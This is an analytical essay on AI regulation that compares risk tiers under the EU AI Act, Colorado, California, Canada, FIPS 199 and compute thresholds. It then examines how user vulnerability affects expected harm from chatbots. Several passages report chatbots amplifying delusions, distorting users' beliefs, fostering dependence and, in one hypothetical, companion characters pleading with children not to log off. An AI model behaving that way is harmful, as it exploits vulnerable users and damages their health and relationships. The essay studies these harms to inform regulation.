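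General-purpose chatbots are harder to assign to a tier. If a provider presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. That would make the assistant high-risk, particularly if such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertisements show a manager using the assistant to choose between candidates. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that the presumption may be hard to rebut.

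Under these two positions, a general assistant could be high-risk because someone might use it to rank CVs, while a text-only companion app with two million teenage users is not. The list was written around institutions that make decisions about people, such as employers, banks, schools and the police, and a companion app makes no such decisions. The Commission reviews the list every year, but Article 7 lets it add uses only within the eight existing areas. Companion chatbots do not fit easily into any of these areas, so classifying them as high-risk would probably take new legislation.

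Suppose the provider of a general assistant clearly excludes hiring in all its materials, but an employer builds a CV-ranking service on it. Under Article 25, a firm that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The employer would then have to produce the technical documentation and manage the risks for a system whose inner workings it may not be able to examine. A small firm could take on these duties without realising it, because it can start ranking candidates with just a well-written prompt.

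### What the high-risk tier requires of deployers

Most high-risk duties fall on the provider, which must manage risks, control the quality of its data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Article 26 covers the deployer. The employer in the example must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
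- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, tell the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk, and stop using it in the meantime
- report serious incidents
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
- tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them, or to help make them

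Before using a high-risk system on its existing staff, an employer must also inform them and their representatives. A separate article gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before first use, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what specific harms they could suffer. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

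This part of the Act comes closest to requiring a deployer to examine its own circumstances, but it applies to few private firms. It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance. The bank and a city council that uses the CV scorer must therefore carry out an assessment. An ordinary private employer does not have to, even if it uses the same software to reject 4,500 people a year.

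These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the December 2027 date is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

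This exemption spares firms the cost of rebuilding old products, but it also gives them a reason to leave those products unchanged. Suppose the vendor finds in 2028 that its CV scorer undervalues people who have taken parental leave. If the repair is a substantial modification, making it would bring the whole system under the high-risk rules. Discrimination law would still give the vendor's customers a reason to demand the repair.

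A shortage of technical standards was one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an approved European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Paul, Weiss notes that the new dates will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

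### How much risk may remain

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider makes the first judgement.

European medical device law also required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and this wording proved both strict and vague. As Fraser and Bello y Villarino recount, the Commission objected in 2010 to an international standard that equated the phrase with the British ALARP standard. The standards body later clarified that European firms had to reduce risk without taking economic considerations into account. The organisations that certified devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

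The final AI Act softened the Commission's proposed language. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", which is close to the wording Parliament wanted. They need to consider only risks that they can reasonably address through design or by supplying information, and their measures must be "appropriate and targeted". Parliament also wanted residual risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, but the final Act left out the word "reasonably".

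Suppose the CV scorer rejects some suitable applicants, and each such rejection does €2,000 of harm. The vendor could retrain the model on better data for €100,000, which would prevent 100 of these rejections a year, or €200,000 of harm. It could then spend €500,000 a year on a second model to check the first, which would prevent another 50, or €100,000 of harm. Any of the tests would require the retraining. The second model costs five times the harm it prevents, so it fails a cost-benefit test, and whether ALARP requires it is arguable. But it is technically feasible, so a literal reading of Article 9 would require it, and would also require a third and a fourth model.

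The literal reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, which also provides for an "appropriate balance" in how providers meet the requirements. Something close to ALARP seems the most sensible interpretation, because it takes cost into account but gives it less weight than harm. No court has confirmed this. ALARP also doesn't settle how much discrimination or loss of privacy is tolerable, so Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators and affected people to have a say instead of leaving the judgement to the firm that sells the product.

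The phrase about technical feasibility applies to system design. For risks that design cannot remove, the provider must add controls "where appropriate" and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Paying recruiters to reread rejected CVs is an operating decision for the employer, and Article 26 does not tell the employer how much residual risk it may accept. The employer has to stop using the system only when it has reason to think that normal use may present a risk serious enough to meet the Act's definition.

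### Colorado and California

Colorado's initial approach resembled the EU's. Its 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered systems that made a consequential decision about a person or were a substantial factor in one. Deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. They also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year and after any substantial change, and tell the state's attorney general if they discovered discrimination. A deployer that took the required steps would be presumed to have used reasonable care, though a court could still find otherwise.

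That law never took effect. The legislature postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from January 2027. The new bill drops the general duty of care, the risk programme and the impact assessment. Deployers must instead tell people that they use automated decision-making technology (ADMT), explain adverse decisions, let people correct errors in their personal data and offer human review.

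The new duties are much cheaper. If 2 percent of the 4,500 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the employer would spend 45 hours a year on them. The duties also give a concrete remedy to an applicant whose CV the software misread. But they are poor at revealing patterns across applicants. A woman who asks why she was rejected may learn that her score was 61 and find no error in her data, without learning that women score five points lower on average than men with the same experience. Only the employer or the vendor has the records to discover that. Existing discrimination law gives them a reason to check, but the 2024 Act would have required them to.

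California's privacy regulator has written its own ADMT rules, and firms that already use such technology must comply by January 2027. They cover significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. The difference from Colorado lies in how much of the decision the software must make:

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| The law applies if the software | materially influences the decision | replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making |
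| Recruiters properly read every CV, with the score in front of them | Probably covered, if the score affects their choices | Not covered |
| Recruiters read only the top 500 | Covered | Probably covered for the 4,500 nobody reads |
| Software rejects applicants with no human involvement | Covered | Covered |

In California, software substantially replaces a human decision if a business uses the software's output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves recommendations too quickly to analyse them would not count as involved.

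California thus lets an employer leave the regulated category by adding real human review, whereas the EU keeps the employer in the high-risk tier and requires human oversight. California's approach gives firms a reason to involve people. This employer might prefer reading the other 4,500 CVs, which would take 375 hours a year at five minutes each, to doing the paperwork. But reviewers who see a score of 31 before they open a CV may reject it because of the score, and those applicants then lose the protection of the rules. Colorado's broader test would still cover them, but it requires someone to decide when influence becomes material.

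A covered Californian employer must carry out a risk assessment, notify applicants before it uses the tool and, on request, tell them how it used the tool in their case. People can generally opt out of automated decision-making technology, but an employer need not offer applicants an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess how well they would do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

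### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019, binds federal departments and not private firms. Before a department launches a system that makes or supports an administrative decision, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This is a questionnaire about the project, the algorithm, the data, the type of decision and its effects on people. The answers produce an impact score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. Further questions about consultation and safeguards produce a mitigation score. If that reaches 80 percent of its own maximum, the department deducts 15 percent from the impact score. The result determines the level:

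| Level | Score | Likely effects of the decision | Some of the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Explain common results |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Get an outside expert review or an equivalent; give notice in plain language |
| III | 51–75% | High and difficult to reverse | A person makes the final decision; staff complete training |
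| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | More extensive review; repeated training; approval by the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Departments must also publish the results of the assessment, so outsiders can dispute the answers. The scheme can assign different levels to systems that the EU would place in a single tier. For example, a department's CV scorer might be rated Level II if it helps fill temporary summer jobs and Level III if it controls entry to a career.

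The scoring creates a peculiar incentive because good preparation can remove the requirement for a human decision. For example, an impact score of 55 percent would put the CV scorer at Level III. If the department consulted widely and documented its safeguards well enough to earn the deduction, the score would fall to about 47 percent, which is Level II, where software may decide without direct human involvement. That is reasonable if the other safeguards have reduced the risk, but the questionnaire mostly records whether the department has taken certain steps, not whether they worked. A department should have to show test results before it gets the lower level, as with the carmakers' controllability rating.

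### Security categories and training compute

Risk tiers predate AI regulation. US federal agencies have used them to sort their information systems since 2004 under FIPS 199, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each agency separately rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality (someone reads the data), integrity (someone alters or destroys it) and availability (nobody can use it). The rating is low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm.

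An agency that used the CV scorer might arrive at:

{(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

The highest of the three ratings, here moderate, becomes the rating of the whole system and determines the agency's starting set, or baseline, of security controls. NIST's current baselines contain 149 controls and enhancements for low-impact systems, 287 for moderate and 370 for high. The agency can then adapt the baseline to its circumstances, which accounts for some of the context the rating leaves out.

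FIPS 199 considers only the impact of a failure and leaves likelihood for later in the process, which makes the first step quick and avoids guessing about attackers. But the three questions are about information security. If the CV scorer marks women down because of its training, nobody has stolen, altered or blocked anything, so the rating does not change. An AI deployer could adapt the method by adding a fourth question about the harm the system would do if it worked as designed but gave bad answers.

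Other laws sort AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Under Article 51 of the EU Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is:

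compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 9 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ and crosses the threshold, although the extra text is unlikely to make the model suddenly dangerous. The EU therefore lets a provider argue that its model does not deserve the systemic-risk label, and lets the Commission apply the label to smaller models that do.

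Training compute is nearly useless for setting a deployer's duties, although a developer can calculate it before anyone uses the model, it is harder to dispute than an estimate of harm, and it is a rough guide to capability, though better training methods weaken that connection. The shop's returns assistant and the companion app could run on the same model and so have the same training compute. A simple CV scorer with a million parameters, trained on a billion tokens, would need about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, less than a billionth of the EU threshold, and could still reject thousands of people unfairly. Compute thresholds are meant to address a flaw or dangerous ability in one powerful model that spreads to every firm that uses it. The duties that follow, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, belong to the company that trained it.

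### The hiring tool under each scheme

The table applies each scheme to the CV scorer as if its user were an organisation the scheme covers, which for Canada and FIPS 199 means a government department. Some of these schemes exempt smaller firms or give them lighter duties.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Who sorts first | Result for the CV scorer | Main consequence for the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
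| EU AI Act | Intended uses | Provider | High-risk | Oversight, monitoring, logs and notice from December 2027 |
| Colorado's 2024 Act (never applied) | Systems behind consequential decisions | Developer and deployer | High-risk | Reasonable care, risk programme and yearly impact assessment |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | Decisions that ADMT materially influences | Deployer | Covered | Notice, explanation, correction and human review |
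| California's ADMT rules | Significant decisions without human involvement | Deployer | Probably covered for CVs nobody reads | Notice, access to information and risk assessment |
| Canada's Directive | Government decision systems, by score | Department | Perhaps Level II or III | Expert review and notice; at Level III, a human decision |
| FIPS 199 | Information systems, by impact of a security failure | Agency | Perhaps moderate | A baseline set of security controls |
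| Compute thresholds | Models | Company that trained the model | Far below the threshold | None |

The schemes mostly agree that this tool matters but differ on what to do about it. The EU tries to prevent bad decisions by controlling the product and its use, Colorado now relies mainly on rejected applicants to notice and complain, and Canada requires a person to decide once the score is high enough. An employer that operates in the EU and Colorado will need both the monitoring and the complaints process. They complement each other fairly well, since monitoring can reveal a pattern of errors that individual complaints miss, and a complaint can reveal an error that looks normal in the statistics.

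### Boundaries and self-classification

Firms just above a tier's threshold have a strong reason to move below it. Suppose complying with the EU's high-risk rules would cost a recruitment software vendor €400,000. Software that puts CVs into a searchable database is exempt under the Commission's draft, but adding a label that marks some applications as "less useful" would probably make it high-risk. The vendor might drop the label to avoid the cost, which is what the law intends if the label is dangerous. It might also drop a feature that would help recruiters find good candidates they usually overlook.

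More tiers make each step smaller, as Canada's four levels do, but they also create more boundaries to dispute. A continuous scale would have no boundaries, but every firm would need a reliable estimate of its expected harm, and few have one. Like other fixed rules, sharp boundaries do the least damage where the duties are easy to meet, such as telling users that a chatbot is a machine.

In most of these schemes, the organisation that would bear the duties is the first to decide whether they apply. For example, a vendor claiming the Article 6(3) exception assesses its own system. If wrongly claiming the exception would save it €400,000 and risk a €4 million fine, the vendor can expect to gain financially unless the authorities have at least a 10 percent chance of catching it. Even an honest vendor may favour the cheaper interpretation when the wording is unclear.

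The EU relies on documentation and publicity to keep vendors honest about these claims. The vendor must record why the exception applies and why the system does no profiling, and must enter the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed to abolish this registration in the Omnibus, but Parliament and the member states kept it in a simpler form after the EU's data protection authorities objected, as Paul, Weiss reports. Keeping it was probably right, because an authority cannot easily investigate an exempt system that it has never heard of. The Commission also encourages deployers to check the database before they buy. An employer that finds its CV scorer registered as a "narrow procedural task" should ask the vendor to explain why the exception applies.

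Independent classification would remove the conflict of interest, but someone would have to examine thousands of scheduling tools and document sorters to find the few that rank people. Random audits may be better value. If an authority audited one in five exempt systems and detected three in four of the false claims among them, a dishonest vendor would face a 15 percent chance of being caught, enough to make cheating unprofitable in the example.

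Even when systems are classified accurately, the harm they can do varies widely within a tier. A village shop that uses the CV scorer to choose between 20 applicants has the same Article 26 duties as a recruitment platform that screens a million a year. If half of all applicants are suitable and the software wrongly excludes 1 percent of them, a shop that hires once a year will exclude one suitable person every ten years, while the platform will exclude 5,000 every year. The platform's errors are also worse for each person, because someone its software misjudges may get the same low score from every employer that uses it, whereas someone the shop rejects can apply next door.

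The Act leaves some room to adjust. Under the same wording, a regulator could expect far more oversight from the platform, with its million applicants, than from the shop, with its 20. But as is usual with flexible standards, neither can tell how much is enough. A legislator could keep the list to decide which deployers have duties, then scale the most expensive duties by the number of people affected and how easily they can recover from a mistake. The shop might only have to read the CVs of the people it rejects, which would take less than two hours at five minutes each. The platform would have to test its software for errors across different groups of applicants and publish the results.

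## How user vulnerability changes expected harm

Chatbot users often differ greatly in how easily they are harmed, but scaling a duty by the number of people affected treats everyone as equally vulnerable. A small group of users may suffer most of the serious harm, and a firm that looks only at the average can miss that group.

### Expected harm, group by group

A deployer can divide its users into groups, work out the expected harm for each and add the results:

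expected harm = Σ (n × p × s)

Here n is the number of people in a group, p is the probability that any given person in the group is harmed in a year, and s is the size of the harm. Σ means "add up over all the groups".

Suppose a companion app has a million users. For 2 percent of them the chance of serious harm in a year is 1 in 1,000, and for the rest it is 1 in 100,000. If every serious harm counts equally, the sum looks like this:

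| Group | Users | Yearly chance of serious harm | Expected cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 67% |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.8 | 33% |
| All users | 1,000,000 | About 1 in 34,000 | 29.8 | 100% |

The average risk of 1 in 34,000 overstates the risk to most users about threefold and understates the risk to vulnerable users by a factor of 34.

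An update that makes most users safer can also increase total expected harm. If it halved the risk for the 980,000 lower-risk users and raised it by half for the 20,000 higher-risk users, 98 percent of users would be safer and a satisfaction survey would probably show an improvement, but expected cases would rise from 29.8 to 34.9.

The mix of users affects expected harm as much as the software does. Suppose a second app runs the same model for the same number of people but advertises to lonely people, so that 10 percent of its users are vulnerable. It can expect 109 serious cases a year, and the difference from the first app is due entirely to the deployer's marketing.

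Halving the risk for the 20,000 vulnerable users would prevent ten cases a year, compared with about five from halving it for everyone else, which would require a safeguard that reaches 49 times as many people. But a firm can target a safeguard at vulnerable users only if it can identify them.

### Rating advice for a particular person

Kempermann and colleagues tested how much a safety rating depends on who receives the advice. They used about 2,700 Reddit posts to write everyday questions about health and money, six on each of eight themes, and put the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who reported working in health care or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

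OpenAI's o3 model then rated each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a particular client. The generic ratings were about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable clients, the same replies scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For the least vulnerable clients they scored 5 or 6, so the generic score slightly understated safety for that group.

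People may explain their situation when they ask for help, so a second experiment added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. The researchers chose the facts either by what the professionals thought most relevant or by what regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. Scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, which left a gap of about a point. Both methods gave similar results, partly because the lists were so alike. On health questions, they shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts. Users apparently know what matters, but five facts are too few to make the advice safe for someone with many problems.

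Nobody checked o3's ratings against human experts' ratings on a large scale. Such a check would be noisy, because clinicians who judged chatbot replies in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Kempermann and colleagues also used just three clients for each theme and level of vulnerability, and tested single replies instead of long conversations.

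Part of the fall in scores is due to the study's design, because a judge who learns that a client is ill, indebted and alone should see more danger. A score of 3 out of 7 is also not a probability, so a deployer cannot use it as p. Still, scores fell for all three models and both subjects, which is enough to justify testing a chatbot with profiles of vulnerable users before launch, but not to set a legal pass mark.

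### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations that contain explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent may be unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) used the attachment figure as evidence that some users are at risk of emotional dependence.

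ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so 0.15 percent was about 1.2 million people.

The estimates could easily be far off, because OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch more real cases. Suppose 0.05 percent of users were at risk, and the detector caught 90 percent of them but also flagged 1 in 1,000 other users. It would flag about 0.145 percent of all users, and more than two-thirds of those would be false alarms. On the other hand, a suicidal user who asks only for help with homework would not appear in the figures.

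Anthropic has published a comparable figure for its chatbot, Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation risked distorting the user's beliefs or actions. This fits the idea that p is higher for vulnerable users, but the same AI model rated both vulnerability and distortion risk from the same transcript, which may have exaggerated the link.

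The definition of a mental health conversation affects the count even more than the choice of detector. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, examined 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. They counted 0.21 percent as mental health conversations when the definition required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90 percent when any mental health content was enough. A law that required safeguards in "mental health conversations" could therefore apply to about 23 times as many conversations under the broader definition.

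Surveys produce much higher numbers because they measure habits. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for help with their mental health, as have almost half of those in severe distress. Most of these people are not in danger on any given day.

### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

All these figures help to estimate n, the number of vulnerable users. Estimating p requires evidence about what chatbots do to them.

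*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week controlled trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

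The assigned type of chatbot made little difference. After controlling for time spent, people who used either of the chatbot's two voices finished less lonely than people who typed, by only 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Personal conversations left people 0.03 points lonelier than open-ended ones, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

More worryingly, people who used the chatbot for longer each day finished lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more, without either change causing the other. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but this is equally hard to interpret because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot.

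A trial of this size also cannot detect rare, serious harm. At the average risk in the companion app example, the expected number of serious cases among 981 people over 28 days is about 0.002. Researchers would have to repeat the trial roughly 450 times to expect one serious case.

A November 2026 experiment is better evidence about the effect of using AI at all. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared 306 people who gave up AI for two weeks with 319 who gave it up for one day. Loneliness fell more in the first group, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100 if giving up AI had no effect. But participants knew which group they were in, so some may have felt better because they expected to. The experiment also studied AI use in general, so its result may not apply to companion apps or to people who are already unwell.

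Other experiments found that companion chatbots *relieve* loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that they did so better than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as well as talking to a stranger. In one study, texting a human peer every day helped more than using a chatbot, although the peers had met briefly beforehand.

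These findings are compatible because a companion app's effect, like its marginal risk, depends on what it replaces. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) similarly links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less human contact, but people who already have little human contact may also be more likely to keep using companions. A July 2026 review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, treats dependence and the displacement of human contact as documented in some user groups but not yet measured as causal effects across a population.

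### Children, older people and people with mental illness

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.2 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice by November 2025, up from about 13 percent in the team's previous survey. Of these, 63.3 percent had told nobody. In the carmakers' terms, the hazard is less controllable because no parent or friend can notice a bad answer.

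The figure for England was much lower. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.7 percent of pupils had used AI for mental health support in the past year. Its survey listed AI among many sources of support, whereas the American researchers asked young people whether they had ever sought advice from a chatbot when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

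Among English pupils, the odds of using a chatbot for support were about 1.4 times as high for those who had ever harmed themselves and 1.6 times as high for those who often felt lonely. This correlation does not show that chatbots made anyone lonely, but it does suggest that a firm should not estimate its share of vulnerable users from national averages, because the young people who turn to a chatbot for support are unusually vulnerable.

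There is little evidence about older people. Fang and colleagues found that older participants finished slightly more dependent on the chatbot, but this was an exploratory result from a group with an average age of 40, so it is almost no evidence about an isolated 85-year-old. Older people may also be less exposed. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 812 psychotherapy outpatients at a German hospital and found that about 46 percent of those under 30 had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, compared with 10 percent of those aged 60 or over.

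Among these German patients, 197 chatbot users answered a question about personal crises. Of those, 121 had turned to a chatbot during a crisis, and two-thirds of the 121 found it unhelpful, although patients' ratings of chatbots were otherwise generally positive. This result may overstate how often chatbots are unhelpful in a crisis, because people whom a chatbot helped through one may be less likely to visit a psychotherapy clinic.

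The best evidence on psychosis comes from medical records. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients in Tennessee and found 28, or 0.013 percent, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of these cases and trigger new ones in three.

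The Tennessee study says its figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but the two measure different things. OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms in a single week, whatever the cause. The Tennessee study counted patients whose clinicians had recorded harmful chatbot use over more than three years, so it missed anyone whose clinician never asked. Clinical notes also can't show how a patient would have fared without the chatbot, because becoming psychotic may itself lead a person to use a chatbot more.

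A Danish study has the same difficulty. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that 38 of 126 psychiatric patients whose notes mentioned chatbots had suffered potentially harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. A doctor is more likely to mention a chatbot that has caused trouble, so these figures do not mean that chatbots harm 30 percent of such patients. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, nevertheless told Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots are "risky if you have a severe mental illness". This is sensible advice for a patient with schizophrenia, because caution does little harm and a relapse can be terrible, but it does not give a regulator a value for p.

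Collections of reported harm are even less useful for this purpose. Delusions featured in 102 of the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), but such reports leave out people who came to no harm, so they can't be used to estimate how likely harm is. They are more useful for deciding what to test for, which on this evidence should include lost sleep and compulsive use.

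### Vulnerability that comes and goes

Age is easy to build into a rule because it changes slowly and predictably, but many other vulnerabilities are temporary. A user may become vulnerable after a parent dies, for example, and recover within months. Vulnerability can also develop during use. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis.

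The 20,000 vulnerable users in the example might be the same people all year or a changing group. If each is vulnerable only once, for two weeks, 520,000 of the app's million users will be vulnerable at some point in the year. Expected harm among them is still 20 cases, but a list of vulnerable accounts would be completely out of date after two weeks.

OpenAI's weekly figures also don't show whether the same people are counted each week. The 0.15 percent with signs of suicidal planning could amount to anywhere from 0.15 percent of users over a year, if they were always the same people, to nearly 8 percent, if they were different people every week.

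A firm can deal with lasting vulnerability when a user signs up, for example by checking age. But a sign-up question about past psychotic illness would probably have missed most of the Tennessee patients, because 17 of the 28 cases were first episodes of psychosis. To deal with temporary vulnerability, a firm has to look for signs of distress in users' conversations, which means analysing some of the most private things they write.

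### More likely harm and worse harm

A person can be vulnerable because harm is more likely or because the same event would do more damage. Suppose two users each have a 1 in 100 chance of losing £2,000 by following a chatbot's bad investment tip. The expected loss is £20 for both, but the first has savings of £200,000, while the second has £2,500 and owes rent. If losing the money would be five times as bad for the second user, her expected harm is equivalent to an expected loss of £100 for the first.

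The factor of five is a value judgement, and a firm that calculates only in pounds has in effect chosen a factor of one. When p and s are both higher, the effects multiply, so a group with twice the probability of harm and three times the severity has six times the expected harm per person.

The distinction also affects which safeguard makes sense. Better advice would lower the probability of loss for both investors. Suggesting that they start with £100 would limit the loss if the advice was still wrong, and that limit would matter much more to the second investor. Similarly, a crisis referral may not prevent a teenager's distress, but it can bring help before the distress leads to an injury.

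### What a restriction takes away

The simplest way to protect the 20,000 vulnerable users would be to exclude them, which appears to prevent 20 serious cases a year. That is correct only if the app does them no good. Suppose it also averts serious self-harm for some of them, by calming them down or persuading them to call someone:

| Share of vulnerable users for whom the app averts serious harm each year | Cases the app causes | Cases the app averts | Effect of excluding them |
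|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 fewer cases |
| 1 in 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 fewer cases |
| 1 in 500 | 20 | 40 | 20 more cases |

Nobody has a reliable figure for the first column. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* notes that a small proportion of users have reported that an AI companion prevented a suicide attempt, but warns that feeling helped does not establish clinical safety. It calls for studies that follow high-risk young people over time.

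Most young users said they felt helped. In the American survey, 91.7 percent of those who had asked for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful, although only a quarter chose "very". In the English survey, 55.9 percent called AI support helpful and 12.8 percent called it unhelpful. These ratings are weak evidence of benefit, because Sharma and colleagues found that users were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or actions.

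The evidence of benefit is stronger for chatbots that deliver structured therapy than for open-ended companions. In several randomised trials, therapy chatbots reduced symptoms over short periods. A rule that kept people with depression away from every chatbot would therefore block one of the best-supported uses. Restricting only open-ended companions would keep therapy chatbots available to them.

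How much a user would lose from a ban also depends on what other help they have. Of the 662 English pupils who had used AI for mental health support, 92.1 percent had also had help from elsewhere, such as friends, school, a health service or other websites. A ban might have little effect on most of the 662, but it would take away the only support that the remaining 52 reported.

A firm can often reduce the danger without excluding anyone, for instance by ending very long late-night sessions or stopping the chatbot from discouraging users from seeing friends. A firm with a million users, 20,000 of them vulnerable, could apply such limits to everyone to avoid having to identify the vulnerable ones. That works well if the other 980,000 would hardly notice the limit, but a nightly cut-off would also affect a nurse who finishes a shift at three in the morning and wants someone to talk to.

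## Laws that require more when users are children or in crisis

Legislators who want to protect vulnerable users can either have firms identify those users or restrict everyone. Some laws ban firms from exploiting vulnerable people, or require them to consider children when they assess risks. Others impose duties once a firm knows that a user is a child, or require the firm to find out. Others make the child-safe version the default for everybody.

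### Europe's ban and its duty to consider children

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour, or is meant to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers deployers as well as providers. A firm can break it unintentionally, because the effect on behaviour is enough.

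Suppose a companion app's characters plead with fourteen-year-olds not to log off, and some of the children lose sleep and miss school. A regulator would have to show that the app exploited the children's age, which would be hard if the characters plead with users of all ages. The article does not mention loneliness or grief, although severe depression might count as a disability.

Article 9(9) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. From December 2027 this requirement will apply to software that monitors school exams, which is on the high-risk list. Most companion apps are not high-risk systems, so the requirement will not cover them.

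### What a firm has to know about age

American states have mostly tied their extra duties to age, so the effect of these laws depends on how much a firm has to know about its users' ages. Suppose a companion app has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18 and 18,000 are vulnerable adults. Only 30 percent of the minors give their true age when they sign up. An age check would recognise 90 percent of the minors but mistake 5 percent of the adults for children.

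| When the child protections apply | Minors protected | Adults restricted | Vulnerable adults protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the firm knows that a user is a minor | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| After a compulsory age check | 90,000 | 45,000 | 900 |
| To everyone by default | 100,000 | 900,000 | 18,000 |

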